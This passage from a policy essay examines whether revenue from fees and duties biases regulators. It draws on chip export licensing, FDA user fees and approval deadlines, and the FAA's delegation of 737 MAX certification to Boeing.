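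Sales that owe no duty could help show whether leaders want revenue or simply favour exports. BIS will consider some chips case by case even though their performance puts them outside the ranges subject to duty. If leaders want revenue, applications for those chips should fare worse than applications to sell H200s, which are subject to duty, to similar buyers. If leaders simply favour exports, both should fare about equally well.

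Companies that pay fees usually want faster decisions in return, and a legislature can write deadlines into the fee law, as Congress did for drug reviews. An official with an unfinished review on the last day may find approval the easiest choice, because a delay counts as a failure and a refusal needs reasons that the official has not had time to establish. This pressure can produce a bad approval even if nobody takes revenue into account, because the official decides without a good estimate of the harm.

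Approvals should then bunch just before the deadline, and those sales should later cause more trouble than ones officials approved sooner. But bunching at BIS would not point to revenue as the cause, because Congress expects most export decisions within 30 days and allows no fee.

**Crowding out.** Paying for one task can draw attention away from others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who divides effort among several tasks and receives a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured results. In the main version, an extra hour of work is equally burdensome whichever task it goes to, so a bonus for one task pulls hours away from the rest. Their example is a teacher who is paid based on test scores and so neglects curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

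Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the bonus should be on any task that competes with it for time. A fixed wage can be the best contract even if an employer can measure some of the work well. They also find that an employer should put tasks that are easy to measure in separate jobs from tasks that are hard to measure.

A licensing office can easily count its licences and income, but not the chips that its inspections kept out of military laboratories. An office that earned money from licences might therefore move staff from inspections to applications. If it did, inspections per approved licence would fall after the charge began, even if the approvals themselves were no worse. But the theory behind this prediction concerns workers' pay, and BIS officials earn no commission, so the effect would require budgets or promotions that depend on licence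 income.

Reviewers rely on applicants' staff and information because applicants know more about their products and customers. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, describe work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty on fields so complex that regulators have to do this. The regulators' decisions may then seem to favour the industry although they are trying to serve the public, and those decisions can still be better than a ban or no regulation. Regulators may also come to see the world as the industry does, a subtler danger that the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture.

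Licence revenue makes a government more likely to rely on the company's own information if wanting the money leaves it with little reason to pay for independent checks. The resulting mistakes should concern facts that only the company knew, such as who was using the chips remotely, and independent testing should uncover them. Agencies that charge nothing can make the same mistakes, so the mistakes would suggest that revenue was a cause only if agencies that earn money made them more often.

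Licence revenue could influence enforcement after a sale is approved. Suppose a buyer passes some of its chips to a military laboratory. If officials revoke the licence, they stop further harm but lose the duty on every later shipment. If they impose a fine instead, the government collects that money and can keep collecting duty by letting the sales continue.

Approval rates could look normal under this route. The signs would be that the licensing office prefers fines to revocations, revokes fewer licences from buyers with large orders still to come, and misses violations that journalists or foreign investigators find first.

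### What would prove capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Political parties need votes and resources, and an industry can supply both. A favourable rule is worth a great deal to a few companies and costs each voter little, so only the companies organise. Stigler's example was the American quota on oil imports, which cost the country at least $5 billion a year and which he thought an informed public would have voted down. People now closely associate the article with "regulatory capture", but it never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

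The imbalance is at least as strong for chips. Nvidia knows roughly what a licence is worth, while the harm from a stronger Chinese military would fall on many people and might take years to appear. Stigler also thought that competition between parties keeps down the price of a political favour, and that a party with no serious rival would "exact a higher price". An exporter of American chips cannot get the licence from another government, so a president who controls the licences can start by asking for 50%.

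Stigler's followers often looked at who gained from a rule and concluded that the winners had captured the regulator. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost every rule benefits somebody. To prove capture, they say, one should:

- give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
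- show that the industry intended the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A motive is not enough to show that an industry has captured its regulator. Many writers have cited an 1892 letter in which the railroad lawyer Richard Olney predicted that the new federal railroad commission would come to take the industry's view. Carpenter and Moss reply that the letter shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected. Even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and is perhaps the best case for capture, they say it is hard to find evidence that the industry caused the shift in policy. They accept that their standard of proof may miss some real cases but think false accusations are far more common.

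For chips, an estimate of benefit and harm that leaves out revenue could serve as the account of the public interest. Causation is the hardest part to prove, because revenue can distort a decision without capture. If Nvidia persuaded the government to loosen its controls, that could be capture, of the kind Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive" because the industry weakens rules that cost it money. If the government loosened the controls because it wanted the revenue, the bias came from the government itself. Huang's testimony fits both explanations, since he welcomed the chance to sell in China as "a big gift" and bargained to pay less for it. Proving revenue bias would require evidence that officials would have refused some of the sales if those sales had brought in no revenue.

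Outsiders can mistake other pressures for the influence of revenue. Christopher Carrigan's study of the American offshore oil regulator, which Moss and Carpenter summarise, found that some of the pressure to favour the industry came from voters and elected legislators.

Even when capture is proven, Moss and Carpenter call it weak if regulation still does more good than harm, and strong if the public would be better off without the regulation. Suppose export licensing prevents harm worth 1,000 a year and costs 200 to run. If biased approvals let through harm worth 300, the system still leaves the country 500 better off, and the sensible response is to repair it. Capture would be strong only if biased approvals let through harm worth more than 800. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare.

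### The case for charging

Fees can pay for better oversight. At the $15,000 a month assumed earlier for each official, the $50 million duty on 10,000 chips would pay about 278 officials for a year, at an agency that has about 600. With more reviewers, the agency would estimate harm better and rely less on the applicant's own information. Fees can also make an agency less dependent on politicians who might press it for approvals.

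Fees do not always give a regulator enough money, however. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed economic regulators in 2021 and analysed 56 responses. Regulators funded by both fees and government were more likely to say that they lacked money. The fees may not be the cause, since governments may add them where budgets are already short. In any case, none of the chip duty goes to BIS. If it did, BIS would have more reviewers, but also a reason to keep the payments coming.

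A charge can also deter sales that matter little to the buyer. If a $20,000 chip costs $25,000 after duty, a buyer who values it at $22,000 will not buy it. But the duty deters only buyers who are unwilling to pay the higher price, and a military laboratory might pay $40,000. If Nvidia absorbs the cost, the duty deters nobody. A charge meant to limit harm would be higher for riskier buyers, whereas the duty is the same for all buyers.

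Defenders could go further and say that revenue should count. If a Chinese buyer pays the 50 in the example, Americans gain 150 in total against an expected harm of 120, and approval looks right. This argument is serious, but it requires the money to come from abroad. If Nvidia pays, much of the revenue is a transfer from American shareholders to the American government. The argument also needs a sound estimate of harm, the figure most open to wishful thinking when money depends on it. People in Taiwan, say, could bear part of the harm without receiving any revenue. Gresser wants officials to decide on impartial analysis and objective security criteria, which amounts to giving revenue no weight.

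The best defence of the duty is that the money goes to the general budget, which largely prevents it from influencing safety decisions through agency budgets, deadlines or crowding out. The sums are also small. At the assumed price, the total duty on all chips approved by May 2026 would be less than a thousandth of the roughly $5 trillion the government collects each year.

Leaders may still care about the money because they can present it as a victory. After the 15% deal, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, warned against a precedent that "incentivizes the government to grant licenses", the Hawaii Tribune-Herald reported in *Trump’s unusual Nvidia deal raises new corporate and national security risks*.

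## Did user fees make drug reviews less safe?

Critics of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have been making Moolenaar's complaint for more than thirty years. The FDA decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, and since 1992 it has charged them for reviewing their applications. Its record is easier to study than that of chip exports because every approval has a date and doctors report patients whom a drug seems to have harmed. Researchers can use this information to check whether the FDA's decisions got worse after the fees began.

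In the late 1980s the FDA took an average of 2.6 years to review a new drug. Grabowski and Wang explain in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* that officials had reason to be slow, because the public blames them for approving a dangerous drug but rarely notices the patients who go without a good drug during its review. AIDS activists made those patients harder to ignore. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), which gave the FDA money for more reviewers in exchange for faster decisions.

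### Who pays, and when

A company pays a one-time fee when it applies to sell a new drug. For an application with clinical data, the fee rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $573,500 in 2004 (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, 2005). BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) values a planned 50% discount at $2 million, which implies that the fee is now about $4 million. Small companies can get a waiver, and drugs for rare diseases are exempt. Other applicants owe the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so it gives the FDA no direct reason to approve anything.

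The annual charges look less neutral because companies pay them for prescription drugs already on the market, and owe nothing for a drug that fails. In 1993 the charge was $6,000 per product, with a separate charge for factories. Since 2018 companies have instead paid a single annual "program fee" on approved drugs, which brings in most of the fee revenue. This resembles a success-based payment that continues for years.

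But the way the FDA sets the fee removes most of the reward. The programme has an annual revenue target, and the FDA sets the charge per product to meet it. Suppose the target for the annual charges is $1 billion and companies sell 2,500 eligible products, so the charge is $400,000 each. If the FDA approves 50 more products, it still collects $1 billion, and the charge per product falls to about $392,000. A growing industry may agree to a higher target at the next renewal, so some link between approvals and revenue remains, but no official could expect to raise money by approving a particular drug.

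The FDA as a whole does depend on the industry. Fees made up 42.5% of its drug centre's $518 million budget in the 2006 fiscal year, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. In the 2014 fiscal year the industry paid $760 million, more than 60% of what the centre spent on reviewing drugs, according to the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills (2014). Comparing the two percentages exaggerates how fast the dependence grew, because the second covers only review spending rather than the centre's whole budget. The European, British and Australian drug regulators also raise most of their budgets from the companies they regulate.

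### What the companies get for their money

The FDA promises to act on 90% of priority applications within six months and on 90% of standard ones within ten months. Priority applications are for drugs that offer a significant advance over existing treatments. The target for standard drugs was 12 months until 1997. To "act" means to finish the review and send the company a letter that either approves the drug or lists the application's problems, so a rejection by the deadline also meets the target.

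No law requires the FDA to meet these targets, as KFF Health News noted in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The fees still put pressure on the agency to meet the targets, because the programme lapses unless Congress renews it every five years. If the FDA kept missing its targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars for staff, according to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012).

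Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates fees and targets with the companies that pay, and Congress makes the final decision (Holland & Knight, 2026). The talks for the 2027 renewal took 127 sessions (Orelli, *BIO 2026*, 2026). The FDA met patient and consumer groups seven times. The seventh meeting lasted half an hour and confirmed that the talks with industry were over (FDA minutes, 2026). Company representatives also help write the FDA's safety commitments. At a January 2026 session on monitoring drugs after approval, the industry side included people from Johnson & Johnson, Amgen and two trade groups (FDA, *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization*, 2026).

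These negotiations probably give the companies more influence than the fee on any one drug does. A company cannot buy an approval, but the industry regularly bargains with the FDA over the agency's budget and review speed, and FDA managers know that many of their staff would lose their jobs if the talks failed.

### Approvals just before the deadline

In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the finding in the same journal that year, and two of them co-wrote a 2017 paper that cast further doubt on it. Cohen, Gurun and Li cite both in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2020) as evidence that the original result may not be robust.

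Carpenter returned to the question in 2012 with other colleagues and more years of data. They first studied the timing of the FDA's approvals of 1,034 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve the drug if it had not already done so. For priority drugs under the six-month target, this chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell by a factor of nearly twelve by the eighth. Before the fee law, there was no such peak in the sixth month. When the target for standard drugs moved from 12 months to 10, the peak moved too, although the drop after month ten was less clear. That shift is good evidence that the deadline caused the bunching.

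They then followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007 to see whether those approved in the last two months before the deadline had more safety problems. They adjusted for the year, the disease, the drug's priority status and novelty, and the company's experience with the FDA. For drugs approved in those two months, the odds of later receiving a boxed warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, were 3.27 times as high, and the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. If 1 in 100 other drugs were withdrawn, 6 or 7 in 100 of these would be.

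Withdrawals are so rare that the size of this effect is very uncertain. Carpenter and colleagues' standard error implies that the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 32. For boxed warnings, the range is about 1.2 to 8.7. The last-minute drugs also had more safety alerts, but their makers were not reliably more likely to discontinue a dosage form.

The FDA could defend its record if the last-minute drugs were harder cases. A drug with a worrying side effect takes longer to review, so it is more likely both to reach the deadline and to cause trouble later. Carpenter and colleagues repeated the analysis with matched drugs that looked alike on paper, and the pattern held, but their data would not include a reviewer's private doubts about a drug. The comparison group helps somewhat because it includes drugs that the FDA approved after the deadline. If difficulty were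 the whole explanation, those drugs should have done badly as well.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect the harm comes from the last steps of a review, when officials settle the wording of the label and consult outside experts. A 2003 survey by government inspectors found FDA staff worried about a rush to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. This would fit the later boxed warnings, since a good drug can do a lot of harm if its first label leaves out a dangerous interaction or gives too high a dose.

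### Do faster reviews cause more harm in general?

In *The risk we bear*, the economist Mary Olson (2008) studied the length of the whole review, whether or not it ended near a deadline, for 310 drugs that reached the market between 1990 and 2001. Average review times fell from 31 months for drugs approved in 1990–1992 to under 17 months for those approved in 1996–2001. Doctors and patients reported 96,751 serious reactions in the drugs' first two years on the market, of which 17,797 ended in death.

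A review ten months shorter was associated with 12% more reports of serious reactions and 11% more reports of deaths, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by AHRQ, the government agency that helped fund the research. The average drug in the study had about 312 reports of serious reactions and 57 reported deaths, so a review ten months shorter would mean roughly 37 more serious reports and six more reported deaths per drug. These are reports of suspected harm, so the drug did not necessarily cause the reaction or death.

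Grabowski and Wang used the same kind of reports to study 293 drugs approved between 1992 and 2002, over their first three calendar years on the market. After adjusting for how much of each drug people used, they found that shorter reviews went with more reports, as in Olson's study, but the link was too weak to distinguish from chance.

The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. In one version of Grabowski and Wang's analysis, a review one year shorter was associated with 1.2 more reported deaths per drug each year. That is a 10% increase on the average of 12, close to Olson's estimate. They attributed this result to a few unusual drugs because it disappeared when they measured review time on a logarithmic scale. But only 18% of their drugs had gone to the FDA before the fee law, compared with 31% of Olson's, so their sample had fewer slow reviews, which made any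 effect of review time harder to detect.

Grabowski and Wang did find one clear safety drawback to speed. Drugs that had been on sale abroad for a year before reaching the United States had about 20 fewer serious reports a year, a reduction equal to a third of the average. American officials had seen how foreign patients fared and could adjust the label or the decision. Faster reviews mean that more drugs reach Americans first, so this protection shrinks. The analysis counts the foreign delay separately from review time, so its null result for review time does not include this effect.

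### Rushing without a fee

Officials also rush when no formal deadline is near. Cohen and colleagues collected approval dates for thousands of drugs in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% in the other countries, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries.

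Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs approved at other times. Cohen and colleagues think officials rush to finish pending work before a break. The FDA's fiscal year ends in September, so annual budget targets can't explain a December rush. The December drugs were no more novel than others, and companies did not seem to time their applications to get a December decision.

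These regulators work under different laws, review targets and funding arrangements, yet all of them showed the surge. A government can therefore create the same kind of harm as the American fee deadlines without charging fees.

Cohen and colleagues also explain why hurried officials approve more drugs, even though rejecting them would be just as quick. The FDA approves most applications it receives, so approval is the default. People count approvals as achievements, and a company will immediately contest a rejection, whereas the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. Officials who license chip exports are in much the same position.

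Their estimate of the extra deaths is rough. The United States and the European Union together approved an average of 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug had about 1,200 adverse reports. A 20% rise across the 77 drugs gives about 18,500 extra reports, of which about 7.6% would be deaths, or 1,400 a year. Under other assumptions the figure rises to 9,000. They caution that the public could still be better off if regulators are normally too strict, because hurried approvals also bring good drugs to patients who need them.

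### Money, deadlines and staff

PDUFA gave the FDA deadlines, more reviewers and a new source of income at once, so comparing drugs approved before and after 1992 cannot show which change affected safety.

Carpenter and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the deadlines. The FDA already had fees and a larger staff when it reviewed all the drugs in their safety comparison, so neither can easily explain why drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had more safety problems than the others.

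The extra staff clearly made reviews faster. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and Carpenter and colleagues found that 100 more employees were associated with a rise of roughly 10% in the monthly chance of approval, separately from the deadline effects. In *Drug Approval Times and User Fees* (2008), an international comparison, Lexchin also names a lack of resources as a major cause of slow approvals. It is harder to tell whether the staff made reviews safer. Grabowski and Wang argue that more reviewers should lower the risk at any given speed, while shorter reviews raise it, so the net effect could be more risk or less. None of the studies measures how staffing alone affects safety.

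Olson's study is the most informative about the fees themselves, because she included both review speed and user fees in the same analysis. After she accounted for speed, the fees had little link with adverse reactions. Grabowski and Wang similarly found no general rise in risk among drugs submitted after the fee law. Both results suggest that any harm from the fees came from faster reviews rather than from officials' eagerness to please the companies.

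They don't settle the matter, though. If depending on the industry made the FDA slightly more lenient towards every drug, researchers would have no unaffected drugs from the same years to compare, only earlier ones. But other things also changed over that period. For example, clinical trials grew larger, which should have made new drugs safer and could have hidden a modest rise in leniency.

The fees may also have drawn effort away from monitoring drugs already on sale. Congress at first reserved the money for new drug reviews. The National Academies found that the drug centre had used its new staff largely to shorten review times and improve related work, and had not built up the full range of skills it needed. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this crowding out.

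For chip exports, the main lesson of the drug studies is about speed. FDA reviewers seem to make worse decisions when they rush, even though they have at least six months, compared with 30 days for most export decisions. The studies did not find that fees made officials lenient, but this is weak evidence about the 25% duty, because the FDA received its fees whatever it decided, while the duty is paid only if the export is approved. Researchers also could not easily repeat the studies for chips, because there is no equivalent of doctors' reports to show when a military laboratory uses an H200.

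### Were the faster reviews worth the harm?

Delaying a drug harms the patients waiting for it. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, tried to weigh the benefits of faster review against its harms. They estimated how much sooner each drug reached patients because of PDUFA and used sales figures to value the extra time on the market. They estimated that drug companies gained $7 billion to $11 billion and consumers $7 billion to $20 billion, a total of $14 billion to $31 billion, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

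To estimate the harm, the researchers assumed that PDUFA caused every safety withdrawal among the drugs submitted under it and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. Even so, they estimated a loss of 56,000 life-years, which they call an extreme upper bound. In the 2005 version of their paper, they also found that the FDA withdrew about 2% to 3% of new drugs both before and after the law.

The estimates of benefit and harm are both less certain than they look. The published benefits correspond to a value of $100,000 per life-year. The 2005 version also mentions $300,000, which would reduce the benefits to between 47,000 and 103,000 life-years, and the low end of that range is below the estimate of harm. The harm estimate covers only drugs that left the market. It omits any harm from drugs that stayed on sale with a late warning, which is the more common outcome of a poor review.

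The largest doubt concerns Vioxx, a painkiller that went on sale in 1999 and left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues counted its victims from voluntary reports, but doctors report only a small share of the harm they see. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If only a quarter of the patients at the low end of that range died, and each lost ten years of life, the loss would be 220,000 life-years, about four times the supposed upper bound for all the withdrawn drugs.

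It is unclear whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market, so PDUFA may have caused only some of that harm, or none. But a few disasters can decide whether the programme did more good than harm, and an average over hundreds of ordinary drugs is a poor guide to how often disasters happen. Most patients probably gained from faster reviews of drugs that turned out to be sound. The case for speed is weakest for approvals that officials rushed through in the last weeks before a deadline, when a little more time would have done patients little harm.

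The balance would be less favourable for chips. Sick people who would otherwise wait get much of the benefit of a faster drug review and bear most of the risk. A faster export licence mainly benefits the seller and the buyer, but the risk falls on other people.

### The 2027 renewal

The FDA's authority to collect the fees ends on 30 September 2027. In August 2026 it published the terms it had negotiated with industry for 2028 to 2032, and it must send its final recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, as the law firm Akin describes in *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). The Trump administration had long been uneasy about the fees but set that unease aside when the talks began, according to BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants ‘America First’ on the table* (2025).

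The government also used the talks to promote American industry. It first wanted a $10 million penalty for companies that ran their first human trials overseas. By April 2026 the industry had apparently persuaded it to offer a discount instead to companies that ran them at home. Under the published terms, a company would pay half the application fee if its evidence included an early-stage trial based in the United States, and only American companies could get the small-business waiver. A fee meant to pay for reviews would also reward domestic investment, much like the planned tariff offset for chip companies.

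Staffing at the FDA is now a separate problem. In March 2025 the government announced it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. Under the renewal terms, the FDA would set aside enough money to return the review programme to its 2025 staffing level, while base fee revenue would fall by about $48 million because of expected administrative savings. Having fewer reviewers meet the same deadlines would be especially bad for safety, because the extra staff were supposed to make the faster pace manageable.

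Under a proposal described in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), if inspectors find factory problems that could block approval, the FDA could extend its target date once, by three months, while the company responds. This would ease deadlines only for manufacturing problems, but Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm from rushing occurs in labelling and outside consultation.

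The FDA has also promised some decisions much sooner than the fee agreement requires. In June 2025 it announced vouchers for drugs that serve national priorities, meant to bring a decision within one or two months. Priority drugs in Grabowski and Wang's sample took an average of ten months under the fee programme, so their results and Olson's provide little evidence about the safety of reviews that short.

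Under the new terms, the FDA would hire an independent contractor to study how it handles first-round reviews and to help reduce avoidable rejections, missed target dates and extensions. The contractor's stated purpose doesn't include finding out whether drugs approved close to a deadline do more harm. At an April 2026 meeting, consumer groups raised concerns about public health outcomes and said that independent researchers needed access to the FDA's data (FDA minutes, 2026). That access would help outsiders study whether deadlines lead to harm.

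## Did delegating certification to Boeing weaken the aviation regulator?

The FDA depends on the industry for much of its budget, but its own staff judge each drug. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether aircraft are safe enough to fly in the United States, leaves much of the judging to the manufacturer. Some Boeing engineers decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether the company's designs meet the safety rules. In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, and several inquiries then examined whether the FAA had delegated too much.

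### Who appoints the reviewers and who pays them

The FAA has used outside engineers for decades, but the present system dates from 2005, when it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) lists its aims as widening the tasks companies could take on, letting more companies take part and standardising oversight. The FAA authorises the company, which sets up a separate unit and selects its members. Under the regulation in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the FAA must also approve the unit's procedures manual.

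The company pays the unit's members, but they answer to the FAA when they do delegated work, as the law firm Adams and Reese's *Organization Designation Authorization* explains. They usually communicate with the FAA through an administrator who also works for the company. In its guidance, the FAA tells them to use the same care and judgement that it would.

The FAA keeps the power to certify a new design and can suspend or end a company's authorisation. It also chooses which findings to make itself for each aircraft, but it delegates more than 90% of certification work on new aircraft and parts to manufacturers, according to a GAO figure in AVweb's *FAA Doesn't Do Most Aircraft Certification Work*.

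Boeing's unit was also much larger than the FAA office that oversaw it, with about 1,500 people to the office's 45, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The report came from the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators that the FAA convened after the crashes. Only 24 of the 45 FAA staff were engineers, and each Boeing airliner programme had two technical staff assigned to it.

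The FAA earns no share of Boeing's sales, so the case cannot show how a payment like the chip duty affects a regulator. Delegation does save the agency money, since 1,500 reviewers would cost it $270 million a year at the $15,000 a month assumed earlier for a licensing official. But the FAA saves that money whether the reviewers accept or reject a design, so the saving gives it no reason to approve any particular aircraft. Boeing does have a reason to want approval, and it sets the reviewers' pay. The FAA's problem is that it needs Boeing's knowledge to judge Boeing's aircraft.

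### How the flight-control software passed

The MAX's engines are larger than those on the previous 737 and sit in a different position, which tends to lift the plane's nose in some conditions. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS acted on readings from one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

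Safety engineers rate each possible failure by how bad its effects could be. A "major" failure, which adds to the crew's workload and reduces safety margins, is usually allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure, which could destroy the plane, is usually allowed about once in a billion hours, and no single fault may be capable of causing it. In a fleet that flies a million hours a year, these limits allow a major failure about ten times a year and a catastrophic one about once in a thousand years. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, which made it acceptable to rely on one sensor.

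The rating assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within four seconds. But in November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic", according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four members of its delegated unit knew about it. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and Boeing said no rule required it to.

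In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. Their minutes recorded a concern that if they called it new, there might be "a greater certification and training impact". A member of the delegated unit agreed to the plan. Boeing's engineers had some reason not to see MCAS as new, since a military tanker already used a version of it. But the international panel thought the two versions differed enough that Boeing should have clearly pointed out the system to FAA technical staff.

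Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. In March 2016, after flight tests, it extended the system to low speeds and raised the limit on each stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. At 0.27 degrees per second, the full movement takes about nine seconds, so a pilot who reacted in four seconds would stop it before halfway, but one who took ten would be too late.

Boeing did not redo its safety analysis, because it considered high speed the critical case. It also reasoned that several false activations were no worse than one, since the crew would correct the plane's balance after each. On the flight that ended in the first crash, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

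Hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

Some of Boeing's delegated staff saw the danger. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Another raised concerns about faulty sensor readings after a test flight in June 2016. Boeing's test pilots discounted those concerns, and the employee did not take them to the FAA. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017.

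Boeing's silence is only part of the explanation, because the FAA had also given up much of its own review. It delegated about 40% of the MAX's certification plans at the outset and more as the project went on. At first it kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own engineers, but later it delegated those too. Boeing scattered its description of MCAS across several documents, and the summary of the system's hazards arrived too late to influence the design. The international panel believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have made the design safer.

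### How the schedule reached the delegated staff

Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on every MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had an option on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing $391 million or more if Southwest bought them all. Boeing made avoiding simulator training a design objective. Any engineer who argued that MCAS needed more pilot training was therefore opposing one of the company's main commercial goals.

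Managers kept a clock in a conference room that counted down to the first power-up and first flight, not to certification. After the first flight, Boeing gave the MAX's chief engineer restricted stock options to thank him for staying on schedule. He later told the committee that when he approved the MCAS redesign, he did not know that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. This is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts, since a company can measure whether it meets a deadline much more easily than whether a design is safe.

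In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its delegated staff. Of those who replied, 39% said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey covered Boeing's delegated staff in general, so it doesn't show how much of the pressure came from the MAX. But Boeing had little reason to exaggerate, and the FAA also found undue pressure when it interviewed these employees. Company procedure discouraged them from going to the FAA. They had to try to solve problems inside their unit first, and they had to submit a summary of any conversation with an FAA engineer.

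The FAA took almost five years to certify the MAX, so its reviewers did not face a short deadline like the one that seems to have hurt drug reviews. Instead, the schedule discouraged Boeing's staff from raising problems that would cause delays.

### Where the inquiries disagree

The inquiries largely agree on the facts about MCAS but disagree about delegation. The international panel, which reported in October 2019, said that most aviation regulators delegate and that with adequate oversight "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety". It blamed thin staffing, limited FAA involvement and poor communication. The FAA set up the panel and had members on it, but most members came from other governments, which had less reason to protect the agency. The panel did not address whether ODA was desirable in general.

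A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary gave the most favourable verdict in January 2020. Its leaders were a retired Air Force general and a former president of the largest pilots' union. The committee judged the certification system effective, wanted to keep delegation, and thought that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have brought a stricter review. Its task was to assess certification as a whole, so its verdict on the system does not rule out a serious failure on one aircraft.

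In September 2020, after 18 months of work and an estimated 600,000 pages of records, the House committee's Democratic staff concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's oversight and that Boeing had an inherent conflict of interest because it employed the reviewers. They documented four instances in which these reviewers failed to represent the FAA's interests, but accepted that not all of these broke FAA rules. The committee staff investigated only Boeing's unit, so their findings are weak evidence about other manufacturers.

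Republicans on the House committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee also criticised Boeing and the FAA. Its staff found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

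*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a February 2021 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also doubted that the FAA could reliably spot the next serious risk at the Boeing unit that handles delegated certification.

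This finding is hard to reconcile with the favourable verdict of January 2020. The FAA followed its own rules and still certified an aircraft whose most dangerous feature it did not understand, so defenders of the system cannot blame people for misapplying it. The House staff were right to treat this as a failure of the system, although that judgement does not show that the FAA should stop delegating.

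### A conflict of interest or lost expertise?

The House staff called the outcome regulatory capture. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, that requires evidence that the industry deliberately turned policy away from the public interest. Much of the MCAS story does not meet that standard, because the officials' lack of information is enough to explain their decisions. The House staff's better evidence is that FAA managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, for example on lightning protection for the 787. The certification staff were closest to the decisions, and in a draft FAA survey from 2020, 56% of those who replied believed that outside influence was affecting safety.

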